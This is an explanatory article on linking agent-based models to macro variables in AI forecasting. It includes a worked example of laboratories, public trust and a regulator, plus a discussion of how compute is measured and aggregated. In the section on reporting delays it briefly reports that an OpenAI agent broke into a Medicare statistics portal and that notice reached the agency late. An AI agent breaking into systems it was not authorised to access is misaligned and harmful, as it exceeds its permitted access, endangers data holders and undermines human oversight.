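# Linking agent-based models to macro variables in AI forecasting: compute, trust and regime change

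## Actors, totals and the loop between them

A coupled micro-macro model is a computer simulation that follows many decision-makers, adds up their actions into totals, and lets those totals affect what each decision-maker does next. In forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), the decision-makers are AI laboratories, governments, firms and members of the public. The totals are quantities such as the total computing power that laboratories own, or the average trust that people place in a regulator. Modellers in other fields usually call the simulated decision-makers "agents". In AI that word already means a software system that carries out tasks by itself, so "actor" is a less ambiguous word for a simulated laboratory or citizen.

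The approach combines two older methods. Agent-based models represent individual actors, and macro models represent totals. Either is enough for many purposes, but combining them is useful because actors and totals can influence each other. For example, a race between laboratories drives up their total computing power, and a high enough total may lead to a law that slows the race.

### Models of totals and models of actors

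Take the computing power of the AI laboratories, "compute" for short. A macro model treats it as one quantity and gives an equation for its growth. The engineer Jay Forrester founded system dynamics, a school of such modelling. Forrester (2009), in *Some Basic Concepts in System Dynamics*, explains that these models need only two kinds of variable. A stock is an amount that has accumulated by a given moment, like the water in a bathtub. A flow is the rate at which a stock changes, like the water from the tap. Company accounts have the same division, with stocks on the balance sheet and flows in the profit and loss statement. For compute the equation might be:

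compute next year = compute this year + chips installed − chips retired

If the laboratories start with 100 units, and each year install new units equal to 40% of their stock and retire 10% of it, they own 130 units after one year and 169 after two. Stocks can also be intangible. One of Forrester's examples is a person's reputation, which good actions raise and bad actions lower. Public trust in an institution can be treated as a stock in the same way.

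Such an equation can contain its own feedback. For example, the installation rate could fall as compute nears the limit of the electricity supply. But the 40% describes the industry as a whole, so the equation does not represent individual actors, such as a company that runs out of money or a government that closes a data centre.

An agent-based model starts from individual actors. The computer keeps a separate record for each laboratory (its chips, its cash, the country whose law it obeys) and a rule for its next move, such as to buy chips whenever a rival owns more and the laboratory has the cash. Total compute is the sum of the chips in these records. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, 2024) gives a technical definition, in which the model has N distinct units, with N much larger than one. Every unit has variables that change over time and may have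 fixed attributes. The system may also have model-wide variables, which change, and constant parameters. Past values, attributes and parameters together determine a probability distribution for the present values, and the computer works forward step by step. It never solves for an equilibrium, such as the price at which supply equals demand.

In Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation, each household has a fixed race and a position that can change. It decides whether to move by comparing the share of same-race neighbours with a tolerance threshold that is the same for every household. Ylikoski (2021) concludes in *Understanding the Coleman boat* that residents who do not favour segregation can still end up in a highly segregated neighbourhood, so an observer cannot infer residents' wishes from the overall level of segregation, or the reverse. By the technical definition, a simulation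 of three laboratories is not an agent-based model, but one that also includes ten thousand simulated citizens is.

*Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* describes the trade-off between agent-based models and equations for totals in modelling contagious disease. The equations assume that everyone in a category is alike and mixes evenly with everyone else. Agent-based models drop those assumptions, but the added detail takes more computing time and makes the models harder to understand, which can limit how many variations a modeller tests.

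### The loop in four steps

A coupled model repeats four steps each time the simulated clock moves forward by a week, a month or a year.

1. Every actor i has a state x_i(t), which lists everything the model records about that actor at time t. For a laboratory this might be chips, cash and plans. Without the subscript, x(t) stands for the states of all actors together.
2. An aggregation map π turns those states into macro variables: Y(t) = π(x(t)). For compute, π is a sum. For public trust it might be a weighted mean.
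3. A further rule sets the regime r(t), meaning the laws and parameters in force, from the macro variables and their history: r(t) = R(r(t−1), Y(t), Y(t−1), …). A licensing law that begins once total compute passes a threshold is one example.
4. Each actor applies its own rule to its own state, the totals and the regime: x_i(t+1) = f_i(x_i(t), Y(t), r(t)), usually with a random element. The clock advances and the cycle starts again.

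If F stands for all the actors' rules together, the loop fits on one line:

x(t+1) = F(x(t), π(x(t)), r(t))

Y holds no information beyond x, because π can recompute it from x at any moment. The regime can't always be recomputed this way. Two simulations may have identical laboratories and compute today but be under different laws, because in one of them compute crossed a legal threshold and later fell back. Y also links the actors to one another. If one laboratory's purchases push the total over the licensing threshold, every other laboratory needs a licence too, even if no rule mentions its rivals. If laboratories watch particular competitors, f_i needs those competitors' states as extra inputs.

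*A Hybrid Agent-Based and System Dynamics Framework for Modelling Project Execution* (Pessoa, Naess and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly this structure to simulate early-stage research projects in the oil and gas industry. Its actors include tasks and team members. At each step, the program adds up the remaining effort on tasks that are open, in progress or in rework. These sums set the flow rates in a macro layer, where work passes from "to do" through internal checks and client review to "approved". The macro layer yields measures such as schedule pressure, and higher pressure can raise team members' productivity or alter their decisions. Pessoa and colleagues write the model as X(t+1) = U(X(t), V(X(t))), which is the equation above without the regime. They judge the results mainly by agreement with expert understanding of such projects. The paper provides decent evidence that the loop can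 run but little evidence that it can forecast.

Schedule pressure also depends on stocks of work that have built up over earlier weeks, which their one-line equation omits because V(X(t)) depends only on the current state. The model's state must therefore include any quantity that accumulates in its own right. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona's definition allows this because a unit can be a feature of the environment as well as a decision-maker, so an electricity grid can have its own x_i.

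### Where the approach came from

System dynamics began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1950s. According to the System Dynamics Society's *Jay W. Forrester and the History of System Dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not explain why employment at their appliance plants in Kentucky rose and fell in a three-year cycle. Forrester worked through the plants' stocks, flows and hiring rules by hand and showed that the company's structure produced the cycle. He published *Industrial Dynamics* in 1961, then applied the method to cities and the world economy.

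In Forrester's city model, a free and perfectly effective job-training programme raised unemployment, a result he was still using in his teaching decades later. Businesses stopped training people themselves. The additional skilled workers increased unemployment among the skilled, and more of them dropped back into the unskilled pool. The programme's visibility also drew unemployed people from other cities. Each of these effects results from decisions by firms and individuals, but a model of totals can represent those decisions only as flows between pools of people.

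In *A Microsimulation of the Macroeconomy with Explicitly Represented Money Flows*, the economist Barbara Bergmann (1974) models the United States economy in miniature, with about 1,000 worker-consumers, six firms, one bank, a financial intermediary, a government and a monetary authority. In each simulated week, firms plan output, hire, set prices and buy materials, while workers collect wages, save and shop. A single routine handles every transaction. It moves money from the buyer's account to the seller's, moves goods from the seller's inventory to the buyer's, and adds the value to gross national product (GNP) if the purchase belongs there. The national accounts are therefore computed from the same entries that constrain the actors, who cannot spend money they cannot raise or sell goods they do not have.

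The totals also affect these people. The intermediary changes interest rates to narrow the gap between bond supply and demand. A consumer who wants a car works out the payments at the current rate and gives up if they would take too much of his income. Even a change of regime is simple to model. To study price controls, Bergmann proposed replacing the firms' pricing routine with one that follows the government's rules, then restoring the original when the controls ended.

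James Coleman introduced sociology's standard picture of these links, now called Coleman's boat, in 1986. As Ylikoski explains it, one arrow runs down from a large-scale fact to the actors' situation, another runs across from their situation to their behaviour, and a third runs up from their behaviour to a new large-scale fact. The actors may be organisations, so the diagram can represent laboratories and ministries. *Causal pathways through Coleman’s boat* (2012) recounts how Coleman illustrated the idea with a simulation game whose players take on roles with set interests. His favourite application was Max Weber's thesis that Protestant doctrine gives believers certain values, which change how they approach economic life and so help to bring about capitalism. Coleman complained that Weber said almost nothing about how the conduct of many individuals combined into a new economic order. A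 modeller has to specify that link, π, because the program will not run without it.

The diagram is a list of links to fill in, and *Explanation in Sociology and Coleman’s Diagram* (2026) distinguishes it from a theory or an explanation. The original diagram runs only once, from an old fact to a new one. Ylikoski adds a return arrow to show that actors' behaviour changes their own and others' later beliefs and opportunities. His example is the US News ranking of law schools. Most deans thought the ranking incompetent and harmful, but applicants used it, so the deans had to care about it. Employers could start to use it too, and each group's response made the ranking matter more to the others.

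He makes another correction that applies to Y = π(x). A community's conversion to Protestantism consists partly of its members adopting new values, so it cannot simply be the cause of those values. Similarly, if public trust is the mean of individual citizens' trust, a fall in the mean is just an overall fall in their trust. The mean has effects of its own only when somebody learns the new figure and acts on it at a later step.

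By the 2000s computer scientists were building many such models. Morvan (2013), in *Multi-level agent-based modeling*, surveys them and explains a problem with ordinary agent-based models. Modellers use knowledge of the parts to build the simulation and knowledge of the whole only to check it, which makes it awkward to let the whole act on the parts. A multi-level model combines several models of the same system, each from a different point of view, or "level", and the levels may use different mathematics and time steps. Morvan and his collaborators built one for forensic work on fly larvae. Simulated larvae crowd together on a cadaver, an equation computes how much the crowd raises the temperature, another model computes the surrounding temperature, and the larvae respond to the temperature around them.

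### One-way and two-way coupling

In one-way coupling, influence runs only from actors to totals or only from totals to actors. In the first case, simulated laboratories can buy chips by their own rules while the program reports the sum, but no actor responds to it. Morvan does not count such designs as multi-level, and gives the simulation platform Swarm as his example. In the second case, a forecaster can set a fixed path for chip supply, which the laboratories adapt to but cannot change. Modellers call such an input exogenous, and a quantity that the model itself produces endogenous. In two-way coupling, the laboratories' orders and the chip supply affect each other.

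Two runs that Bergmann published for 1967 to 1970 illustrate the difference. Both took investment and government spending as exogenous inputs. When she also imposed the path of prices, simulated GNP stayed within 1% of the actual figure in all sixteen quarters. When the simulated firms set their own prices, the largest gap grew to about 1.5% and the match for consumer spending got worse. Neither run was a true forecast, since she was still adjusting parameters ad hoc and relied on macroeconomic data to set most of them. Still, larger errors are to be expected in the second run, because exogenous inputs hold a simulation close to the facts and every link that becomes endogenous is a new place for errors to compound. But a two-way model can address questions that a one-way model cannot. For example, a model with an imposed path of prices cannot be used to study price controls.

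Two-way models also differ in what their levels share. In what Morvan calls weak integration, the levels share only objects, such as a temperature or a chip price. In strong integration, they also share actors. A model would need strong integration if it included a government both as one player in an international negotiation and as a participant in a more detailed model of its own domestic politics.

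Radosavljevic, Sanga and Schlüter (2024), in *Navigating simplicity and complexity of social-ecological systems through a dialogue*, keep an agent-based model and a set of equations separate and carry findings from one to the other instead of coupling them. Their agent-based model of farming, based on a case in Mali, produced runs that looked like poverty traps, but a finite run could not show whether the farmers were really stuck. So they reduced the main causal links to a few equations, analysed those for lasting states, and took the results back to the detailed model to study how differences between farmers matter. For AI, this approach would be less work than a full loop and easier to check, but the equations could not affect a simulated laboratory during a run.

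### Why AI forecasters want both levels

The simplest way to forecast AI is to extend a trend, such as past growth in total compute. This works for as long as the behaviour behind the trend continues. But a trend line doesn't represent the actors who could change course, so if a laboratory halts a project or a government restricts chip exports, the forecaster has to adjust the line by hand. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona argue that economics needs models with a theory of behaviour, which help to anticipate how people might respond to new situations such as the rapid adoption of AI.

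Written scenarios and wargames (exercises in which people play governments and companies) tend to have the opposite weakness. Their actors change course, but often nobody tracks resources and payments. Two players may both plan to use the same scarce chips, or a laboratory may triple its compute without anybody paying for it. A transaction routine like Bergmann's prevents this, because every purchase needs a buyer with money and a seller with stock.

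In AI forecasting, a handful of laboratories and governments matter individually, while the public numbers many millions. If N actors vary independently and by the same amount, the standard deviation of their mean is 1/√N of the standard deviation for one actor. That is a hundredth for 10,000 citizens and a half for four laboratories. One chief executive's change of mind can therefore shift total compute, while one citizen's has no visible effect on average trust. People who read the same news do not vary independently, so the public is less predictable than this calculation suggests. A single model may therefore need to represent laboratories as individual actors and the public with an equation, provided that the public's total has closure. This means that its present value predicts its future as well as full knowledge of the citizens would.

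Other fields already mix the two treatments. Morvan describes a tumour model that represents the mostly inactive core as a single unit and simulates the living cells around it individually. Bergmann simplified further by having each of her six firms stand for an entire sector, and she conceded that this left open whether there was any competition within a sector. A forecaster who merged all American laboratories into one actor would have simpler accounting but could not model the race between them, which may drive the total.

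## A worked example: three laboratories, public trust and a regulator

The loop can be worked through by hand if it has only three laboratories, one figure for public trust and one regulator. The numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. They are not estimates, so the resulting dates and durations are not forecasts. Schelling also started his segregation model without a computer, using coins on a grid, according to *agent based modelling*, an online introduction to the method.

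### The rules

The laboratories start with 50, 30 and 20 units of compute, and each grows by 20% a quarter. They differ in how often their systems cause incidents that upset the public. Per unit of compute, the incident rates are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. If c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the three holdings, the incident load for the quarter is

I = (0.05c₁ + 0.10c₂ + 0.30c₃) / 100

At the start this is (2.5 + 3 + 6) / 100 = 0.115. The smallest laboratory causes more than half of it.

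Public trust, T, starts at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 and follows

T(next) = T + 0.2(0.6 − T) − I

So each quarter trust recovers a fifth of its distance from 0.6 and loses the incident load. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, use an equation of the same form for trust in AI systems that make public decisions. In their model, people influence one another through a network, drift back towards their initial trust and react to controversies. If everyone is alike, puts a weight of 0.8 on current trust and reacts to controversy with a coefficient of −1, their equation becomes the one above. Their model also lets controversies cause further controversies, which the three-laboratory model leaves out. Lai and colleagues call their equation a hypothesis that still needs empirical estimates, so the resemblance is not evidence for the rule. Real trust data also come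 in a different form. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, the share of Americans who thought AI was harming society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September, and there is no obvious way to convert that into points on this scale.

The regulator restricts the laboratories when trust falls below 0.4 and lifts the restriction when trust rises above 0.5. Between those values it leaves the law as it is. A restriction freezes compute and cuts every incident rate by 90%.

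There is some reason to make regulation depend on trust. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that distrust tends to produce demands for stricter rules, citing the banks after 2008 and Germany's closure of its nuclear plants after Fukushima. But the simulated regulator responds automatically, with no legislature, lobbyists or elections in the way, which is a much stronger assumption. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans thought a slowdown in AI development would be a good thing, yet little federal action had followed, according to The Straits Times.

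Rules with separate thresholds for starting and stopping also appear in models that governments have used. Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand*, simulated individuals infecting one another in households, schools, workplaces and the wider community. These infections produce a weekly total of new intensive-care cases. In one example for Great Britain, social distancing and school closures begin when that total exceeds 100 and stop when it falls below 50. These measures reduce contacts between the simulated individuals, so the weekly total affects the later infections that determine its future values.

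Every quarter of the three-laboratory model runs in the same order. First, the regulator reads trust and sets the law. The laboratories then operate under that law and produce the incident load. Finally, trust and compute update for the next quarter. If a different order let the regulator prevent the growth in compute from 120 to 144 units in Run A below, the first restriction would last eight quarters instead of ten.

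### Run A and Run B: the same total in different hands

In Run A, the load of 0.115 reduces trust from 0.600 to 0.485 in the first quarter. The laboratories grow to 60, 36 and 24 units, so the load rises to 0.138. Trust recovers 0.2 × 0.115 = 0.023 and loses 0.138, which leaves 0.370. That is below 0.4, so the restriction starts in quarter 2. By then the laboratories have 144 units, and the restriction reduces their load from 0.1656 to 0.01656.

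Run B has the same laboratories and total, but the laboratories hold 80, 10 and 10 units. The first load is (4 + 1 + 3) / 100 = 0.080. The table shows the load that applies during each quarter, after the regulator has acted.

| Quarter | A: compute | A: load | A: trust | A: restriction | B: compute | B: load | B: trust | B: restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.1150 | 0.600 | off | 100.0 | 0.0800 | 0.600 | off |
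| 1 | 120.0 | 0.1380 | 0.485 | off | 120.0 | 0.0960 | 0.520 | off |
| 2 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.370 | on | 144.0 | 0.1152 | 0.440 | off |
| 3 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.399 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.357 | on |
| 4 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.423 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.392 | on |
| 5 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.442 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.419 | on |
| 6 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.457 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.442 | on |
| 7 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.469 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.460 | on |
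| 8 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.479 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.474 | on |
| 9 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.486 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.485 | on |
| 10 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.493 | on | 172.8 | 0.0138 | 0.494 | on |
| 11 | 144.0 | 0.0166 | 0.497 | on | 172.8 | 0.1382 | 0.502 | off |
| 12 | 144.0 | 0.1656 | 0.501 | off | 207.4 | 0.0166 | 0.383 | on |
| 13 | 172.8 | 0.0199 | 0.356 | on | 207.4 | 0.0166 | 0.410 | on |

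In quarter 2 both industries own 144 units of compute, but only the one in Run A is under restriction, because the outcome depends on which laboratory holds the compute as well as on the total. The restriction starts a quarter later in Run B because its dominant laboratory happens to be the one with the fewest incidents. Concentration alone would not delay it. If the third laboratory held the 80 units and the other two held 10 each, the first load would be 0.255, trust would drop straight to 0.345 and the restriction would start in quarter 1.

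The comparison isolates the effect of distribution only up to quarter 2. After that, the totals also differ because Run B grows for one more quarter before the freeze. Run B's first restriction is still shorter, lasting eight quarters rather than ten, because its 172.8 units cause fewer incidents than Run A's 144.

The length of a restriction depends on where trust is heading. With a constant load, trust stops moving when its recovery equals its loss, so 0.2(0.6 − T) = I, or

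resting trust = 0.6 − 5I

Under restriction in Run A, this level is 0.6 − 5 × 0.01656 = 0.517. Each quarter, trust closes a fifth of its remaining distance from that level, so its recovery slows as it approaches 0.5. Trust fell by 0.230 in two quarters and takes ten more to regain 0.131. The formula also implies that any restriction in this model can end only if it brings the load below 0.02.

In Run A, a restriction suppresses incidents only while it lasts, because none of the rules lets a laboratory become safer. After the first restriction is lifted, the load returns to 0.1656 in quarter 12. One quarter later, trust is at 0.356 and the restriction is back. The laboratories grew during the unrestricted quarter, so the second restriction lasts 25 quarters. After another unrestricted quarter they have 207.4 units, resting trust under restriction is only 0.481, and the third restriction never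 ends.

Epidemic models show a similar relapse when restrictions end. Ferguson and colleagues projected that infections would rise again once governments relaxed their measures, and that a more successful temporary suppression would lead to a larger later epidemic because fewer people would have become immune. *Epicast 2.0* (2025) simulates respiratory disease in the United States. In one scenario, all restrictions end on day 180, when new cases are very low, and a second wave follows about six months later. The laboratories relapse faster because their incident rates jump back immediately.

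### Runs C, D and E: delay, strength and the gap between thresholds

The other three runs each change one rule and keep Run A's starting values. *Epicast 2.0* compares policies using the same random seeds and otherwise identical parameters, so only the policies could cause a difference. The same precaution is easy in the three-laboratory model because it has no random element.

| Run | Change from Run A | What the comparison isolates | First restriction starts | It lasts |
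|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | | quarter 2 | 10 quarters |
| B | compute split 80, 10, 10 | distribution | quarter 3 | 8 quarters |
| C | regulator sees trust one quarter late | delay | quarter 3 | 28 quarters |
| D | incident rates fall only to a quarter | strength of the rule | quarter 2 | for ever |
| E | 0.4 is the only threshold | gap between thresholds | quarter 2 | 2 quarters |

In Run C, the regulator sees the trust figure of 0.370 in quarter 3 instead of quarter 2. During this delay, the laboratories cause a full load of 0.1656, and trust falls to 0.250. Compute also grows to 172.8 units, so the load under restriction is 0.01987 and resting trust is 0.6 − 0.0994 = 0.5006. Trust rises above 0.5 in quarter 30, and the regulator sees this in quarter 31, when the restriction has lasted 28 quarters.

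Most of the increase comes from the extra growth. If compute had stayed at 144 units while trust fell to 0.250, the restriction would have lasted 14 quarters. The figure of 28 is also sensitive to the threshold for lifting the restriction, because resting trust is barely above it. If that threshold were 0.501, Run A's first restriction would still last ten quarters, but Run C's would never end.

A delay of a quarter is realistic for AI incidents. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency 84 days after the agent first got in, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes government documents that show a second delay, of nine days, before the news reached the Prime Minister's office. Unlike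 in Run C, the public did not know about the breach either. But if incidents take a quarter to reach the public and the regulator sees trust immediately, the restriction starts and ends in the same quarters as in Run C, provided that no earlier incidents are still on their way to the public. This is because the regulator still responds to the laboratories one quarter late.

A regulator that knows about the delay can act earlier. Ferguson and colleagues estimated that new measures would take two to three weeks to show up in hospital cases, and they advised Britain to act before intensive-care admissions exceeded 200 a week. In Run C, a regulator that restricts below 0.49 instead of 0.4 would respond in quarter 2 to the earlier figure of 0.485. The restriction would then last 11 quarters, so the earlier trigger removes nearly all of the delay's effect on its length.

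Run D uses a weaker restriction, which cuts incident rates to a quarter of their original values. This leaves a load of 0.0414 and a resting trust of 0.6 − 0.207 = 0.393. Trust rises slowly from 0.370 towards that level, so it never reaches 0.5 and the restriction is never lifted. With Run A's compute, the restriction ends only if the rates fall below about 12% of their original values. A cut to an eighth isn't enough, but a cut to a ninth ends the restriction after 13 quarters.

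Weak rules do not always last longer. Ferguson and colleagues compared a package of home isolation, household quarantine and social distancing with a stronger one that also closed schools and universities. They assumed that each infected person initially infects 2.2 others, and that distancing starts at 100 intensive-care cases a week and stops at 25. Distancing was then in force 96% of the time under the weaker package and 66% under the stronger one. When they assumed 2.6 infections per person instead, the order reversed, with distancing in force 67% of the time under the weaker package and 84% under the stronger one. A likely reason is that the weaker package let more people catch the disease and become immune, although it also led to about 110,000 deaths, compared with 16,000 under the stronger one. The three-laboratory model has no equivalent of an epidemic burning out, so a weak restriction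 in it has no other way to end.

In Run E, the regulator lifts the restriction as soon as trust is back above 0.4. Trust is 0.399 in quarter 3 and 0.423 in quarter 4, so the restriction lasts two quarters. It returns in quarter 5, after trust has fallen to 0.293, and lasts four quarters. The next restriction lasts five. Run E's laboratories are still restricted for eight of the ten quarters of Run A's first restriction. They grow to 207.4 units by quarter 12, compared with 144 in Run A, but trust is then 0.335 instead of 0.501.

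Moving the lower threshold in the epidemic model had a comparable effect. Ferguson and colleagues projected 13,000 deaths over two years if distancing stopped when weekly cases fell to 25, and 16,000 if it stopped at 75. Both projections assumed a starting trigger of 100 cases a week, the stronger package, and each infected person initially infecting 2.4 others. Stopping at 25 made each period of distancing longer but did not change the share of time spent under distancing.

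Because of the gap between thresholds, the laboratories in Run A are unrestricted in quarter 1, when trust is 0.485, but restricted in quarter 9, when it is 0.486. Modellers call this dependence on history "hysteresis".

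## Adding up compute and measuring trust

Total compute was the wrong summary for predicting when the first restriction would start in Runs A and B, because it doesn't show how much each laboratory holds. Anyone who builds a coupled model has to choose what to record about each actor and how to combine those records into a macro variable. For compute and trust, both choices can change the forecast.

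### Five aggregation maps

The table applies five common aggregation maps to the starting positions of Run A (50, 30 and 20 units) and Run B (80, 10 and 10 units).

| Map | How to compute it | Run A | Run B | A question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | add all holdings | 100 | 100 | How much electricity do the laboratories need? |
| Mean | sum divided by the number of laboratories | 33.3 | 33.3 | How much does a laboratory hold on average? |
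| Weighted mean | average incident rate, weighted by compute | 0.115 | 0.080 | How many incidents does a unit of compute cause? |
| Share below a threshold | fraction of laboratories with under 25 units | 1/3 | 2/3 | How many would escape a rule that starts at 25 units? |
| Maximum | largest single holding | 50 | 80 | How large a training run can one laboratory carry out? |

The sum and the mean are the same in both runs, but the other three measures differ. The weighted mean is the one that matters for trust because it equals the first quarter's incident load. An unweighted mean of the incident rates would be 0.15 in both runs, hiding the difference in incident load.

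The maps also respond differently to events. If the second and third laboratories in Run A merge, the sum stays at 100 and the maximum at 50, but the mean rises from 33.3 to 50. A law that starts when mean compute passes 40 would start because of the merger. The maximum responds only to the largest laboratory's purchases until a rival overtakes it. The share of laboratories below a threshold can stay constant while they all grow, then change suddenly. In Run A, one laboratory in three is below 25 units in quarters 0 and 1, and none is in quarter 2.

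### Chips, operations, power and algorithms

AI chips differ too much for a simple count to be a useful measure of compute. In the first quarter of 2024, the chip designer Nvidia sold about 139,000 H20s, which it designed to comply with United States export controls. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, rates these as equal to about 21,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the most widely used AI chips at the time.

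That comparison uses operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures compute in H100-equivalents, or H100e. To convert a fleet of chips, Epoch AI divides each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so one million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. The figures come from chip specifications, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy for real performance.

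Electrical power is a third measure. A model needs it if the grid can limit growth, and laboratories sometimes disclose it but not their chips. But a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of the chips inside it, so a gigawatt of data centres provides only about half the compute of a gigawatt of the same chips.

Power also grows more slowly than operations, because newer chips do more with each watt. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives corresponding estimates of 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e. So OpenAI's power roughly tripled each year while its operations per second roughly quadrupled. Dividing power by the number of H100e gives about 1,900 watts per H100e at the start of the period and 1,100 at the end.

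The conversion depends on a guess about which chips OpenAI had. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assumes that OpenAI's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's recent sales. Suppose Nvidia sold equal numbers of one chip that needs 1,500 watts and another that needs 1,000. An extra 100 megawatts would then power 40,000 of each. If newer chips made up a larger share of OpenAI's mix than of Nvidia's sales, this method underestimates OpenAI's compute.

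*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found a similar spread of growth rates for the leading AI supercomputers. Each year, the number of chips and the performance per chip both grew by a factor of 1.6, which together imply that total performance grew by a factor of about 2.6. Power needs grew by a factor of 2.0 and hardware cost by 1.9. A model's projections will therefore depend on which of these series the modeller uses to calibrate "compute".

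Peak operations are also a poor guide to inference (running a trained model for users), which depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) uses an index of how much inference work for AI agents each chip can handle. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all chips sold so far rose 4.6-fold by this index, but only 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations. A Russian-language news report of the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), gives a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1 for the 4.6-fold increase and describes the assumed workload, in which each request has 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) already in memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips provide about 73% of capacity for that workload but only 50% of peak operations. The index is still calculated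 from hardware, and in a test with the language model Kimi K3, actual throughput on one of the newest chips was about half the calculated figure.

The fourth measure, effective compute, is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A laboratory with 100 units of physical compute that finds a way to get the same results from half the computation has 200 units of effective compute. The measure is convenient because capability depends on both hardware and algorithms, and *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation, is built around it. The paper acknowledges that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to one number, although an improvement may help more at some scales of computing than at others.

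Total effective compute is the sum of each laboratory's compute multiplied by its own algorithmic multiplier. If the laboratories in Run A have multipliers of 2, 1 and 1, the total is 2 × 50 + 30 + 20 = 150. Multiplying their combined compute of 100 by the average multiplier gives 133, which is too low because the largest laboratory has the best algorithms. If that laboratory publishes its method and the others adopt it, effective compute rises to 200 without any new chips, so checking hardware totals cannot reveal errors in effective compute.

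### How much compute there is

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because chips take time to reach a data centre and be installed. About 16 million were running if that takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. A model in which chips start running the day they are sold could therefore overstate the compute in use by two thirds.

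The same estimates put cumulative sales in mid-2025 at about 12 million H100e. Multiplying by Li's growth factor of 2.6 gives roughly 31 million by mid-2026. This figure is rough because it combines two estimates made half a year apart, but it is more current than the 20 million.

Epoch AI estimates that the compute of chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Some evidence points to a further slowdown, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may only last until Nvidia's next generation of chips. The total stock of compute responds to such changes with a delay because it includes chips sold in earlier quarters. It tripled during 2025 and grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so its growth rate seems to be approaching that of sales.

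These totals are uncertain. The upper end of most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals for chip sales is about twice the lower end. The totals also do not subtract retired chips. This matters little while recent purchases make up most of the stock, but it would matter more in a long simulation in which sales level off.

A simulation should also draw the total amount of compute first and then divide it among companies, which is safer than drawing each company's compute independently from its published range. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that the errors are correlated, because uncertainty about Nvidia's total sales affects every buyer at once. If Nvidia has sold between 8 and 12 million chips, and company A owns 30% of them and company B 25%, then A has between 2.4 and 3.6 million and B has between 2 and 3 million. The ranges overlap, but A is always ahead. Independent draws would sometimes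 put B in the lead and start a race dynamic that the evidence rules out.

### Owners, users and double counting

Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic, the laboratories at the centre of most AI forecasts, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them from cloud companies, and Epoch AI counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company.

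A separate set of estimates covers use. These are for December 2025:

| Laboratory | Compute used, median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because their parent companies do not disclose how they divide their chips. Much of Google's compute is unavailable to DeepMind because Google rents it to other firms or needs it for other products, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026). A model that gives DeepMind all of Google's roughly five million H100e would make it the clear leader, but estimates of the compute each lab uses put it about level with OpenAI.

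The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the world's running compute if chips take one quarter to install, and 51% if they take two. Epoch AI concluded in May that the five probably had less than half. This seems right if installation takes one quarter, but if it takes two, the odds are close to even.

Adding the laboratories' 6.1 million to the owners' 20 million would count the same chips twice. This mistake is easy to make when a simulation has both cloud companies and laboratories as actors and each record has a field called "compute". Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) avoids it by not adding a tenant's chips to the operator's. A simulation can record one owner and one current user for each chip, then total the chips by owner or by user without adding the two totals together.

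Some compute is hard to assign to either column. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and OpenAI earns revenue from the chips used but does not control them. Counting them would raise OpenAI's compute by around 25%, and Epoch AI gives 50% as an upper bound. Joint ventures make ownership similarly hard to assign.

Which column to use depends on the rule that will use it. A tax on data centres falls on owners, while a race between laboratories depends on how much compute each can use. For a national law, the location of the chips may matter more than who owns or uses them. Customs records suggest that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

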